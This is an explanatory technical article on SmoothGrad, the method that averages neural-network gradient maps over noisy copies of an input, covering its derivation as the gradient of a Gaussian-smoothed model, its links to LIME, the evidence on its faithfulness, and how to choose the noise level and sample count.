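# SmoothGrad: averaging gradients over noisy copies of an input, its variants and the evidence on its faithfulness

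## Noisy gradient maps and the averaging procedure

SmoothGrad is a method for explaining the output of a neural network, most often one that classifies images. It makes several copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, computes how sensitive the network's output is to each pixel in every copy, and averages the results into a single heatmap. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues introduced it at Google in *SmoothGrad* (2017) because an older, simpler kind of heatmap tends to be covered in bright specks with no visible connection to the object in the picture. Averaging removes most of the specks, but the 2017 paper left open whether it also gives a better account of what the network responds to.

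### Class scores and gradient maps

A digital image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A classifier takes this list, x, and computes a score S_c(x) for each class c, such as "gazelle" or "spoon". The score is also called a logit, and the class with the highest score is the classifier's answer. Most classifiers then convert the scores into probabilities, but explanation methods usually explain the scores themselves. Sarpong and Commey (2026) take the logit as the quantity to explain in their survey of such methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

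Now change one of the input numbers slightly and leave the rest alone. The rate at which the class score responds is the partial derivative of S_c with respect to that number, and the full list of these rates is the gradient:

M_c(x) = ∂S_c(x) / ∂x

Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network. Arranging the list in the shape of the image and colouring each entry by its size produces a gradient map, which many papers call a saliency map or sensitivity map.

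The numbers in the map have an exact meaning. For a small change δ to the image,

S_c(x + δ) ≈ S_c(x) + M_c(x) · δ

so if the entry for a pixel's red value is 3, raising that value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, describe the entries as local coefficients: close to this image, and only there, the network behaves like a weighted sum of its inputs, and the gradient lists the weights. The restriction matters. A feature can contribute a great deal to the score and still have a derivative near zero, because the score has already levelled off with respect to it. The literature calls this saturation, and several rival methods exist to get round it.

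The way the gradients are turned into a picture also affects how noisy it looks. Smilkov and colleagues took absolute values for photographs because the sign depends on context. For example, a dark ball on a bright background gives a negative gradient, while a white ball on a dark background gives a positive one. For handwritten digits, which are always white on black, the sign carries information about the class. They also capped the values at the 99th percentile, because a few pixels have much larger gradients than the rest and can otherwise make the map almost entirely black.

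### The speckle and the fluctuation conjecture

The first example in the 2017 paper is a gradient map for a photograph of a gazelle. Bright pixels are somewhat denser around the animal but are also scattered across the background, and they match the regions a person would pick out only roughly at best.

Smilkov and colleagues proposed that the derivatives themselves fluctuate sharply under changes to the image too small to see, because of how these networks are built. Most use the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network made of ReLUs and weighted sums is piecewise linear, so the space of possible images is divided into many small regions. Inside each region the score is a plain weighted sum with one fixed gradient. At the border between regions the gradient jumps, although the score does not. Ordinary training rewards correct scores and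 puts no direct pressure on neighbouring regions to have similar gradients. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, a 2025 paper on a related averaging scheme, cites measurements in which gradient noise grows with the depth of the network, and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the gradients of deep networks as shattering towards white noise.

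The 2017 paper offers one experiment as evidence. The authors took an image x, drew a single sample of Gaussian noise ε with a standard deviation of 0.01, and followed the straight line x + tε as t went from 0 to 1. The two end images look identical to a person, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. At each step the authors recorded the partial derivatives of the class score with respect to the red, green and blue values of one pixel. They divided these by the largest entry in the whole gradient, so that a swing would show up only if it was large relative to the rest of the map. All three values swung considerably, so a gradient map made at one end of the path would have given that pixel quite a different brightness from a map made at the other end.

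This shows that such fluctuations occur for one pixel of one image in a network from 2017, but not that they cause the speckle. The paper presents the causal explanation as a plausibility argument that needs further evidence for or against it. It also raises another possibility, that averaging sharpens the maps because random noise affects different textures differently.

### The algorithm

If the gradient at a single point is partly an accident of where the point happens to lie, an average over the neighbourhood should be more informative. An exact average is out of reach, since an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers and the neighbourhood extends in all of those directions. SmoothGrad estimates it by sampling:

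1. Fix the class c, a noise level σ and a sample count n.
2. Draw a separate Gaussian random number, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, for every number in the image, and add them to the image.
3. Compute the gradient map of the noisy copy for class c.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh noise until there are n maps.
5. Average the n maps entry by entry, keeping the signs, and only then convert the result into a picture.

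In symbols, with ε₁ to εₙ standing for the n draws of noise,

SmoothGrad_c(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ M_c(x + εᵢ), εᵢ ~ N(0, σ²I)

SmoothGrad computes n gradients instead of one. The noisy copies are independent, so a graphics processor can handle them in batches, and the network needs no retraining or other changes. "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the image's value range usually worked well, and that the maps changed little beyond 50 copies. As n grows, the average approaches the gradient of a smoothed model, whose score at x is the original network's average score over noisy copies of x.

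A made-up score with a single input, S(x) = x + 0.001 sin(1000x), illustrates how the averaging works. The sine term never shifts the score by more than 0.001, so a plot of S looks like a straight line of slope 1. But the derivative is 1 + cos(1000x), which goes from 0 to 2 within a distance of about 0.003. Averaging the derivative over points scattered around x with a standard deviation of 0.005 cancels the cosine almost completely, and fifty random points already give 1 with a typical error of about 0.1. This works only because the gradients keep their signs, which lets the positive and negative swings of the cosine offset each other. Variants that square the gradients before averaging lose this cancellation and measure the mean squared gradient instead.

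Step 3 can use another method in place of the plain gradient, and Smilkov and colleagues tried two. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a straight path from a reference input, such as a black image, to the actual image, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass. Averaging over noisy copies made both methods' maps look more coherent but required more computation. If Integrated Gradients uses m steps along its path, combining it with SmoothGrad takes n × m gradients. Because SmoothGrad can be added to almost any gradient-based method, Wang and colleagues classify it as post-processing.

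SmoothGrad can also be applied to scores that don't belong to a class. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trace a prediction back to the regions of training images that influenced it. They compute their maps by differentiating a measure of similarity between a training example and a test example, then average the gradients over 50 noisy copies, with noise at 10 per cent of the pixel range. One reason they give for smoothing is that it makes the heatmaps "more visually appealing".

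### How the 2017 paper judged the maps

Smilkov and colleagues worked with Inception v3, a large photograph classifier of the time, and a small convolutional network for the MNIST handwritten digits. They judged the maps by eye instead of using numerical scores, because no one knew what the correct map for an image was.

One criterion was visual coherence, meaning that the highlights fall on the object and not the background. The authors inspected a random sample of 200 images and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps when it worked, but it was prone to failure, especially on images with a uniform background. SmoothGrad helped most on those images. The authors could not explain the contrast, but suggested that the smoothness of the class score might depend on the image's statistics.

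The SmoothGrad paper also examined how well the maps discriminate between objects. In an image that contains both a dog and a cat, the map for "dog" ought to concentrate on the dog and the map for "cat" on the cat. The paper scaled each map to the range from 0 to 1, subtracted one from the other, and coloured the difference from blue through grey to red. If a method discriminates well, one animal appears red and the other blue. In the examples shown, SmoothGrad separated the two better than the other methods, and guided backpropagation seemed the weakest.

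These comparisons are weak evidence by later standards. The method's inventors judged the maps themselves, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 200 images favoured each method. Coherence is also an awkward criterion because it assumes that the network relies on the object. Wang and colleagues discuss a classifier that mistakes a husky for a wolf because of snow in the background. A map that highlighted the dog would look excellent but hide the cause of the error. *Feature salience* (2026) raises a related concern about attribution methods in general: the objects people want to see highlighted often stand out from their surroundings anyway, as brain lesions do in a scan, so a method biased towards conspicuous structures can appear correct because of that bias.

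The paper's other experiment added random noise to the training images, an old way to stop a network from fitting its data too closely. This also made the gradient maps cleaner for both networks. The effect seemed to add to that of SmoothGrad, since noise in training and at explanation time together gave more coherent maps than either alone or neither.

This result is more relevant to the cause of the speckle than the paper suggests. Averaging at explanation time changes only the map, but adding noise in training produces a different network, whose plain gradient map has less speckle even without averaging. So at least some of the speckle depends on what the network has learned. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, point to a similar pattern in earlier work, where networks trained to resist adversarial examples (inputs with tiny alterations chosen to cause errors)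 had much cleaner maps than ordinary ones.

### Artefact or true description

Smilkov and colleagues also considered the alternative to their conjecture, that the maps are faithful and pixels scattered seemingly at random across the image really are central to how the network classifies it. If so, SmoothGrad would be deleting information. They wrote that one cannot tell in advance which explanation is right.

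Two years later, Kim and colleagues objected that a family of methods rested on explanations of the speckle that nobody had rigorously verified, and they tried to refute the view that the speckle faithfully reflects the network. They covered the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a 10 by 10 patch of random pixel values, and trained a network on the result. The patch carries no information about the class, and test accuracy barely changed. The gradient maps were still nonzero on the patch, so they concluded that such maps can be untruthful. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a patch that is useless for the task may still move the network's score a little, in which case a nonzero gradient is correct. Kim and colleagues concede something like this when they argue that irrelevant features pass through the ReLUs because the network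 fails to filter them out.

Network architecture gives better evidence that the noise is an artefact. Many networks shrink the image as they process it, either by keeping only the largest value in each small block (max-pooling) or by moving a filter two pixels at a time (a stride of 2). *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives a small example in which a 2 by 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves over a blank 16 by 16 image with a stride of 2, and the outputs are added up. Each pixel is multiplied by exactly one of the four weights, so the gradient map of the sum is a regular grid of 1s and −1s even though the image is uniform.

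Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, found the same kind of pattern in full-sized networks. In a ResNet50, a standard photograph classifier, the fine-grained component of the gradient jumped at each max-pooling layer, even when the network was untrained. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced it markedly. The researchers also tested how much this component helps the gradient predict the change in output when the input changes slightly. With the component filtered out, the gradient predicted the actual change nearly as well as the full gradient did, and far better than a gradient of zeros or a shuffled gradient. Much of the speckle therefore had little predictive value in the networks they tested.

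That is not yet a general answer. The grid pattern comes from the network's design, but it is also part of the function the network computes, and some changes to the input would reveal it. In 2025, Bacha and George used SmoothGrad but still called it uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model or only reflects the limits of the method.

### Clarity and faithfulness

The dispute is about faithfulness, the degree to which a map reflects what the model's output depends on, and looking at a map cannot reveal it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because anyone able to see whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and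 would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a text classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights would help users make better decisions but would have nothing to do with how the classifier works. By this standard, the 2017 inspection of 200 images measured plausibility.

Recent studies of other heatmap methods show that maps can look good yet differ in faithfulness. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared several kinds of map for a network that classifies breast scans. In their malignant example, every method that explains a specific class highlighted the lesion. But when they removed image patches in the order each map ranked them, the network's confidence fell much faster for some methods than for others. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*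 (2026) reports that the sharper of two kinds of map was less faithful. When only the region it highlighted was left visible, the network's confidence dropped by 97.40 per cent on average, because the network used the whole hand and the map marked only the fingers. This figure needs some caution, since Wang and colleagues warn that the measure favours maps that highlight large areas.

SmoothGrad's faithfulness is also hard to judge because "what the output depends on" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the size of the change to the input. For infinitely small changes, the plain gradient is exact by definition, including its specks, and averaging can only move the map away from it. In the made-up example above, a derivative of 0 at some point is correct for such changes but a poor guide to what happens when x moves by 0.1. Removing a whole region of the image is a larger change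 again, and neither map is guaranteed to predict its effect. Each faithfulness test uses a particular change, and Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is the most faithful.

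## The average as the gradient of a Gaussian-smoothed model

The noise level in SmoothGrad affects more than how clean the map looks. It also determines which function the map describes. Fix a class, write f for its score, and define the smoothed model f_σ as the average of f over Gaussian noise around each input:

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)], ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here E means the average over all possible noise draws. As the number of samples grows, the SmoothGrad map converges to the gradient of f_σ, a function close but not identical to the network's score.

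### From an average of gradients to the gradient of an average

Suppose first that the n noise draws are fixed. The average score (1/n) Σᵢ f(x + εᵢ) is then an ordinary function of x. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the gradient of this average is exactly the SmoothGrad map for those draws. Letting n grow without limit gives the identity

∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)]

Moving the derivative inside an average over infinitely many draws needs justification. Sarpong and Commey allow it when the gradient grows no faster than a polynomial. The logit of a ReLU network meets this condition because it consists of finitely many linear pieces and so has only finitely many different gradients. The gradient is undefined on the borders between the pieces, but the borders have no volume, so a Gaussian draw lands on one with probability zero and the identity is still exact.

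Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, reach the same result through convolution, which replaces each value of a function with a weighted average of the values around it. The weights come from a function called the kernel, which in SmoothGrad is the bell curve of the noise. Differentiating a convolution gives the same result as convolving the derivative, so the gradient of the smoothed network equals the smoothed gradient of the original network. Zhou and colleagues also prove that the SmoothGrad average is an unbiased estimate of this smoothed gradient and converges to it. Their general formula allows noise from any distribution and reweights each gradient to correct for the choice. The sampling distribution affects how quickly the average converges but not its limit, which depends only on the kernel. If the noise is drawn from the kernel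 itself, the weights cancel and the formula reduces to SmoothGrad.

Their framework requires a kernel that is zero outside some bounded region, but a Gaussian is never zero. This doesn't matter in practice because a Gaussian's tails shrink fast enough for the averages to exist.

This convolution acts on the space of possible images, so it doesn't mix neighbouring pixels of the heatmap as a blur would. SmoothGrad averages each pixel's gradient over noisy copies of the image, so a speck survives if it appears in all of them. The gradient of the stride-2 filter from *Smooth Deep Saliency*, for example, is the same grid for every image, so SmoothGrad returns the grid unchanged. With max-pooling, however, noise can change which pixel in a block is the largest, and the average then spreads the gradient over the block.

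### A form that needs no gradients

The smoothed model's gradient can also come from scores alone. Write the average as an integral over the noisy images u = x + ε, with φ_σ for the density of the noise:

f_σ(x) = ∫ f(u) φ_σ(u − x) du

Now x appears only inside the density. Differentiating a Gaussian density with respect to x multiplies it by (u − x)/σ², and u − x is just the noise ε. Hence

∇f_σ(x) = E[ε f(x + ε)] / σ²

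To use this form, one adds noise to the image, multiplies the noise by the resulting class score, averages the products over many draws and divides by σ². Because the noise has mean zero, the average product for a pixel is the covariance between that pixel's value and the score, which is positive if higher values of the pixel tend to go with higher scores.

The equality of the two forms is known as Stein's lemma. For example, both give 3σ² for f(x) = x³ at x = 0. The first averages the derivative, 3x², over the noise, which gives 3E[ε²] = 3σ². The second gives E[ε⁴]/σ² = 3σ⁴/σ² = 3σ².

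The second form works when a user can only query the model, such as through a web interface, although it usually needs more noisy copies for the same accuracy. This form also connects SmoothGrad to a family of explanation methods that don't use gradients.

### The slope of a fitted line

Suppose someone wants to summarise the model around x with a linear function, b + w · ε, where ε is the displacement from x. Least squares chooses b and w to minimise the average squared error under Gaussian noise:

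E[(f(x + ε) − b − w · ε)²]

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = E[f(x + ε)], which is the smoothed score f_σ(x). Doing the same for w gives E[ε f(x + ε)] = σ²w, so

w = E[ε f(x + ε)] / σ²

This is the gradient-free form from above, so the slope of the best-fitting linear function is the SmoothGrad map. Requiring that function to pass through the network's actual score f(x) does not change the slope, because subtracting a constant from f does not alter its covariance with the noise. In this sense, SmoothGrad is the best linear predictor of how the score changes under random displacements of size σ.

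LIME is a widely used method built on the same idea. It perturbs an input, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple model to them as the explanation. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that SmoothGrad and a version of LIME for continuous inputs have the same expected output. Their version, C-LIME, draws Gaussian perturbations and fits a linear model by ordinary least squares. It leaves out three parts of LIME:

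- the weights that make nearby samples count more, which Gaussian sampling makes unnecessary because it already favours points near x
- the penalty on complicated explanations
- the step in LIME's default software that sorts continuous features into bins

The theorem also covers noise correlated between features. If the noise has covariance matrix Σ, both methods return Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)), where a is the noisy input.

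Agarwal and colleagues checked the result on small networks with two hidden layers of 10 units each, using simulated data and data on bankruptcies of Polish companies and purchases in online shopping sessions. The average distance between the two explanations shrank as the number of perturbations grew, and they judged the two equivalent from about 100 perturbations. SmoothGrad converged faster. The inputs had at most 15 features, so the experiment doesn't show how many samples an image would need.

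The equivalence between averaging gradients and fitting a line to the model's scores depends on the noise being Gaussian, and it does not extend to LIME as people usually run it. If the noise is instead uniform between −a and a, the average gradient of f(x) = x³ at x = 0 is a², but the least-squares line has slope 3a²/5.

### A ripple at two scales

A made-up function with one input makes the effect of σ concrete:

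f(x) = x + 0.05 sin(40x)

The function rises steadily with a ripple on top. Its slope is 1 + 2cos(40x), which runs from −1 to 3. Gaussian noise leaves the straight line alone and multiplies a sine wave of frequency ω by exp(−σ²ω²/2), so finer ripples fade sooner. The slope of the smoothed model is

1 + 2 exp(−σ²·40²/2) cos(40x)

At x = π/40, about 0.079, the cosine is −1 and the raw slope is at its lowest. The table gives the slope there for several noise levels.

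| Noise level σ | Amplitude of the ripple in the slope | Smoothed slope at x = π/40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 2 | −1 |
| 0.02 | 1.45 | −0.45 |
| 0.0294 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.0007 | 1.00 |

The plain gradient and SmoothGrad at σ = 0.1 have opposite signs, and each gives the correct direction for some changes in x. When x increases by 0.01, the function falls by 0.0095. The plain gradient predicts a fall of 0.01, while SmoothGrad predicts a rise of 0.01. When x increases by 0.2, the function rises by 0.15. The plain gradient predicts a fall of 0.2, while SmoothGrad predicts a rise of 0.2, which is a third too large. Increases in x of less than about 0.047 lower the function, and larger ones raise it.

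The two maps describe the function's slope at different scales. The distance between them, the fidelity error, is 2 at this point with σ = 0.1, which is about as large as it can be for this function. Yet the smoothed map better predicts the effect of a step of 0.2. A large fidelity error means that the slope at the point differs from the slope over the neighbourhood, but it can't be used to decide which slope to trust.

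At the intermediate noise level in the third row of the table (σ = 0.0294), the smoothed slope is zero, so a heatmap would show the input as irrelevant. But the function still responds to x, falling for small steps and rising for large ones, and the two effects cancel at this noise level. A dark pixel in a SmoothGrad map can therefore mean either that the network ignores the pixel or that the pixel's effects offset each other.

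Unlike a function with one input, an image has many pixels, and the noise changes them all at once. The gradient entry for a pixel therefore describes its effect averaged over noisy versions of all the others. If the network behaves differently on noisy images, this average can mislead even about the effect of changing one pixel by about as much as the noise does while leaving the rest of the image clean.

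### Explanations as approximations in a neighbourhood

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) generalises the fitted line by treating an explanation as a simple function that approximates the model near an input. To specify one, a researcher chooses a class of simple functions, a neighbourhood (a distribution of perturbed inputs), and a loss that measures how badly the approximation fits. The paper shows that eight popular methods all use linear functions and differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss.

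For SmoothGrad, the neighbourhood is Gaussian and the loss is the average squared distance between the model's gradient and the linear function's gradient. A linear function has the same gradient w everywhere, and the w that minimises this loss is the mean of the model's gradients, which is SmoothGrad. As σ shrinks to zero, this mean approaches the plain gradient. C-LIME uses the same neighbourhood but measures squared error between scores instead of gradients. Integrated Gradients also compares gradients, but its neighbourhood consists of scaled-down copies of the input. The original LIME switches features on and off.

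Han and colleagues then prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. If no linear function fits the model everywhere, then any explanation that works well in one neighbourhood works badly in another, where its worst error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error a linear function can achieve over the whole input space. The proof finds an input where the explanation fails and builds a neighbourhood around it. The theorem rules out an explanation that is best for all purposes, but the bad neighbourhood may be of no interest to anyone.

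In their experiments, the best method depended largely on the type of perturbation used in the test. They trained a network with three hidden layers to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country, such as economic and health data. For 100 test points, they changed the features that each method ranked as least important. A good method should pick features that barely affect the prediction when changed. When they added Gaussian noise to the features, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. When they replaced the features with zero, the best methods were LIME, Integrated Gradients and others whose neighbourhoods involve removing or shrinking features.

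To choose between methods, Han and colleagues propose a minimum requirement called model recovery, which says that the explanation of a linear model should return the model's weights. For continuous inputs, SmoothGrad, C-LIME and the plain gradient meet it, while the other five methods return each weight multiplied by the input value. This is a weak test, because it shows only that smoothing does no harm when the gradient is already constant, and it doesn't distinguish SmoothGrad from the plain gradient. For inputs that can only be 0 or 1, Han and colleagues rule out both, because Gaussian noise produces values that the model doesn't accept.

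The best linear fit to a function can still fit it poorly. For f(x) = x² at x = 0, the smoothed slope is zero at every noise level, although any change to x raises the function. A SmoothGrad map contains the slopes but not the error of the fit, so it cannot distinguish this function from a flat one. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues more broadly that explanations of single predictions carry no information about a complex model's decision function unless one also knows something about the function, for instance that it is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. Reporting σ and the size of the fitting error with each map would supply some of the missing information, but the paper leaves open whether any enriched explanation would be good enough for auditing or regulation.

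### The claim that SmoothGrad does not smooth

One paper denies that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient at all. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, expanded the noisy gradients as a Taylor series, which expresses a function near a point through its derivatives at that point. They then averaged over the noise. Odd powers of the noise average to zero because positive and negative draws cancel, so only the even powers remain. For a single input with gradient M(x), their first theorem amounts to

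SmoothGrad(x) ≈ M(x) + (σ²/2) M″(x) + (σ⁴/8) M⁽⁴⁾(x) + …

plus a remainder that depends on where the series stops. Seo and colleagues reasoned that if SmoothGrad smoothed the gradient, a term in this formula should correspond to the smoothing. They found only the raw map and a series of higher derivatives, and concluded that Smilkov and colleagues had misdescribed their own method.

The algebra is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because for suitably well-behaved functions the complete series equals M smoothed by convolution with a Gaussian. The first correction adds a positive multiple of the second derivative M″, which is negative at a peak of M and positive at a trough, so it lowers the peaks and raises the troughs. The later terms refine the result.

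The ripple confirms this. Its slope is M(x) = 1 + 2cos(40x), and differentiating the cosine twice multiplies it by −1600. With u = 800σ², the series becomes

1 + 2cos(40x) · (1 − u + u²/2 − u³/6 + …)

The bracket is the standard series for exp(−u), exactly the factor by which Gaussian noise shrinks the ripple. Seo and colleagues wrote that computing their series was intractable for a real network, so they could not do this kind of check on one.

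The example also shows why it is misleading to treat SmoothGrad as the raw map plus some corrections. At σ = 0.02, u is 0.32 and three terms of the bracket give 0.731, close to the true value of 0.726. At σ = 0.1, u is 8. The terms begin 1, −8, 32, −85 and reach a size of 416 before they shrink, although the total is only 0.0003, so stopping after a few terms gives a result far from the true value.

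A more basic problem is that the theorem requires a score with several continuous derivatives, and a ReLU network lacks even a continuous first derivative, as Smilkov and colleagues had pointed out. For a single ReLU, f(x) = max(0, x), at x = −0.05 with σ = 0.1, the gradient and all higher derivatives are 0, so the series predicts a SmoothGrad value of 0. But about 31 per cent of the noisy copies land above zero, where the gradient is 1, so the actual value is 0.31. The entire effect of smoothing comes from the gradient's jump at zero, which doesn't affect the derivatives at x. Seo and colleagues assume a squashing function such as softmax before the score, so the score is curved within each region, but the series still misses the jumps at the borders.

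They acknowledge in a footnote that most networks are only piecewise differentiable, and answer that neural networks can closely approximate any smooth function. This doesn't extend the theorem to those networks, because two functions can have nearly equal values and very different derivatives. The ripple, for example, never changes f by more than 0.05 but changes its slope by up to 2. SmoothGrad itself is more stable. By the gradient-free form, if the scores of two continuous models never differ by more than η, their expected SmoothGrad entries differ by at most about 0.8η/σ. Replacing a ReLU network with a very close smooth copy therefore gives almost the same SmoothGrad map, but the individual terms of the series may not resemble anything in the original network.

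Part of the paper's account is correct. SmoothGrad uses information that the gradient at x does not contain, which for a smooth model includes the higher derivatives.

### Where the identity fails

The identity fails if a program takes absolute values before averaging rather than after. Sarpong and Commey define SmoothGrad with the absolute value inside the average and point out that this version is not the gradient of any smoothed model. Gradients with opposite signs can no longer cancel, so the result is at least as large as the absolute value of the signed average, and often much larger.

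Suppose the score for two inputs is x₁ + 0.05 sin(40x₁) + 0.05 sin(40x₂). Over large steps, the score rises steadily with x₁, while x₂ adds only a small oscillation. With noise of σ = 0.1, the signed average of the gradient is 1 for x₁ and practically 0 for x₂. Averaging absolute values instead gives about 1.44 and 1.27, so the two inputs look almost equally important. The absolute version measures how steep the score is around the image, regardless of the slope's sign. Anyone comparing published SmoothGrad results therefore needs to know which version the software used.

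SmoothGrad can also differ from the gradient of the smoothed model when the output has jumps. Let f be 1 when x is positive and 0 otherwise, like a classifier that outputs only its decision. The gradient is 0 everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist, so SmoothGrad returns 0. But the smoothed model rises gradually from 0 to 1, with a slope of about 0.4/σ at x = 0, which the gradient-free form gives correctly. Agarwal and colleagues state their equivalence for any function, and the version of Stein's lemma they cite requires only a derivative that exists almost everywhere and has a finite average size. The step function meets both conditions, yet the equivalence fails, so the theorem also needs a condition that excludes jumps. The logits of ReLU networks have no jumps, but the outputs of decision trees do, as do the hard class decisions that certified classifiers combine by vote.

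Some details of an implementation matter as well:

- If a program clips noisy pixels back into the valid range, the noise is no longer Gaussian near black and white, and the average of the gradients is no longer the gradient of the average score.
- Guided backpropagation does not return the gradient of the score to begin with, so the identity gives no account of what its average means. Han and colleagues likewise exclude it from their framework.

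### Which axioms survive

Researchers also compare attribution methods by axioms, general properties that an explanation should have. Zhou and colleagues use "axiomatization" in their paper's title in a different sense, to mean deriving smoothing methods from theorems about convolution. The table shows how the usual attribution axioms, which Sarpong and Commey collect in their survey, apply to the expected map of a continuous model such as a ReLU network.

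| Property | Average of signed gradients | Average of absolute gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation invariance: networks that compute the same function get the same map | Yes | Yes |
| An input that the model never uses gets zero | Yes | Yes |
| Linearity: the map of a weighted sum of models is the weighted sum of their maps | Yes | No |
| If changing one input from a reference value alters the score, that input gets a nonzero entry | No | Yes, but the entry can be negligible |
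| Completeness: the entries add up to the difference in score between the input and a reference | No | No |

The first two properties hold because both versions depend only on the gradients of the function, and an unused input has a gradient of zero in every noisy copy. Agarwal and colleagues prove linearity for the signed version, but it does not hold for the version that takes absolute values.

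The fourth property fails for the signed version when the score peaks at the current input. For example, if f(x) = 1 − |x − 1|, moving from the reference x = 0 to the input x = 1 raises the score from 0 to 1, but the slopes on the two sides of the peak are 1 and −1, so they cancel at every noise level. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents this cancellation. Saturation can also leave an entry close to zero. If the score levelled off many noise widths from the input, hardly any noisy copies reach the region where it still changes.

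SmoothGrad doesn't satisfy completeness because it has no reference input and doesn't divide up a total. Its entries are rates of change, in units of score per unit of input. If one entry is twice as large as another, the smoothed score is twice as sensitive to that input, but the input didn't necessarily contribute twice as much to the prediction.

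## Choosing the noise level and the number of samples

In SmoothGrad, the noise level σ determines how much the model is smoothed, and the number of samples n determines how closely the computed map matches the smoothed model's gradient. Increasing n reduces the sampling error but doesn't correct a badly chosen σ.

### Where the usual values come from

In 2017, Smilkov and colleagues recommended 10 to 20 per cent noise and about 50 copies. They based this advice on how maps from Inception v3 looked, and the best noise level differed from image to image. The maps stop changing visibly at about 50 copies, but this does not show how accurate their individual entries are.

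Recent papers still use similar values. Bacha and George followed the 2017 advice. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) used σ = 0.1 and 20 copies in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a study of which on-screen objects game-playing networks respond to. They used SmoothGrad to check results from another heatmap method. They ran a formal sensitivity analysis on two settings of their own procedure, but give only one pair of values for SmoothGrad.

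Some measurements support the upper end of the range. In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) pasted handwritten digits onto randomly chosen photographs and trained networks to recognise the digits. The background carries no information about the class, so a good map should rank the pixels in a box around the digit above the rest. Noise of 20 per cent gave the best SmoothGrad maps in most of their experiments. This is better evidence than inspection by eye, but the images were 32 by 32 pixels, and the test checks only whether a map is bright in the right place, not whether its entries predict how the score responds to changes in the input.

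### What more copies buy

If one pixel's gradient has standard deviation s across the noisy copies, its average over n independent copies has a standard error of s/√n. With s = 3, 50 copies give a standard error of 0.42, and reducing it to 0.05 takes (3/0.05)² = 3,600 copies. Bykov and colleagues point out that, for this kind of average, the rate at which the error shrinks does not depend on the number of dimensions. A large image therefore needs no more copies than a small one with the same s.

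An error of 0.42 hardly matters if the true average is 5, but if the true average is 0.3, the estimate has the wrong sign about 24 per cent of the time. If every entry of a 224 by 224 colour image had s = 3 and a true average of zero, about one entry in a hundred would exceed 1.1 in absolute value with 50 copies. After the usual rescaling, these entries would appear as bright specks caused entirely by sampling error.

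A saliency map can look stable long before its individual values are accurate, because viewers notice regions more than single pixels. A 10 by 10 patch with three colour channels has 300 values. If their errors were independent, each with a standard error of 0.42, the patch's average would have an error of 0.42/√300, or about 0.024. Errors in neighbouring pixels are often correlated, so averaging usually reduces the error by less than this.

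The visual evidence fits this account. *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows maps of a dog from VGG16, a 2014 photograph classifier, with noise at 20 per cent. The map settled at around 50 to 70 copies, but specks remained at 100. Zhou, Wang and colleagues attribute these to pixel values outside the valid range, but some may be sampling error, which falls only by a factor of 1.4 between 50 and 100 copies.

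Computing two maps from separate sets of noisy copies would help to distinguish sampling error from specks in the average itself. Specks that recur in both maps belong to the average, and specks that appear in only one are sampling error. A program can also estimate s by keeping a running sum of the squared gradients alongside the sum of the gradients.

The right n also depends on σ, since stronger noise usually spreads the copies over regions where the gradients vary more. For the earlier ripple function at x = π/40, s rises from about 0.002 when σ is 0.001 to about 1.4 when σ is 0.1. Raising σ while keeping n at 50 may therefore make the estimate less accurate.

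A standard statistical technique can reduce the error without computing more gradients by using each noise draw twice, once as x + ε and once as x − ε. Whether this helps depends on the gradient around x, which can be split into a part that changes sign when ε does and a part that stays the same. Averaging the pair cancels the sign-changing part exactly, but the unchanging part is identical in both gradients, so the second gradient adds no information about it. Pairing therefore beats independent draws when the sign-changing part varies more than the unchanging part. For the ripple at x = π/80, a single pair gives the smoothed slope of 1 with no error. At x = π/40, both gradients in every pair are the same, so half the computation is wasted and the standard error is 1.4 times as large as with the same number of gradients from independent draws.

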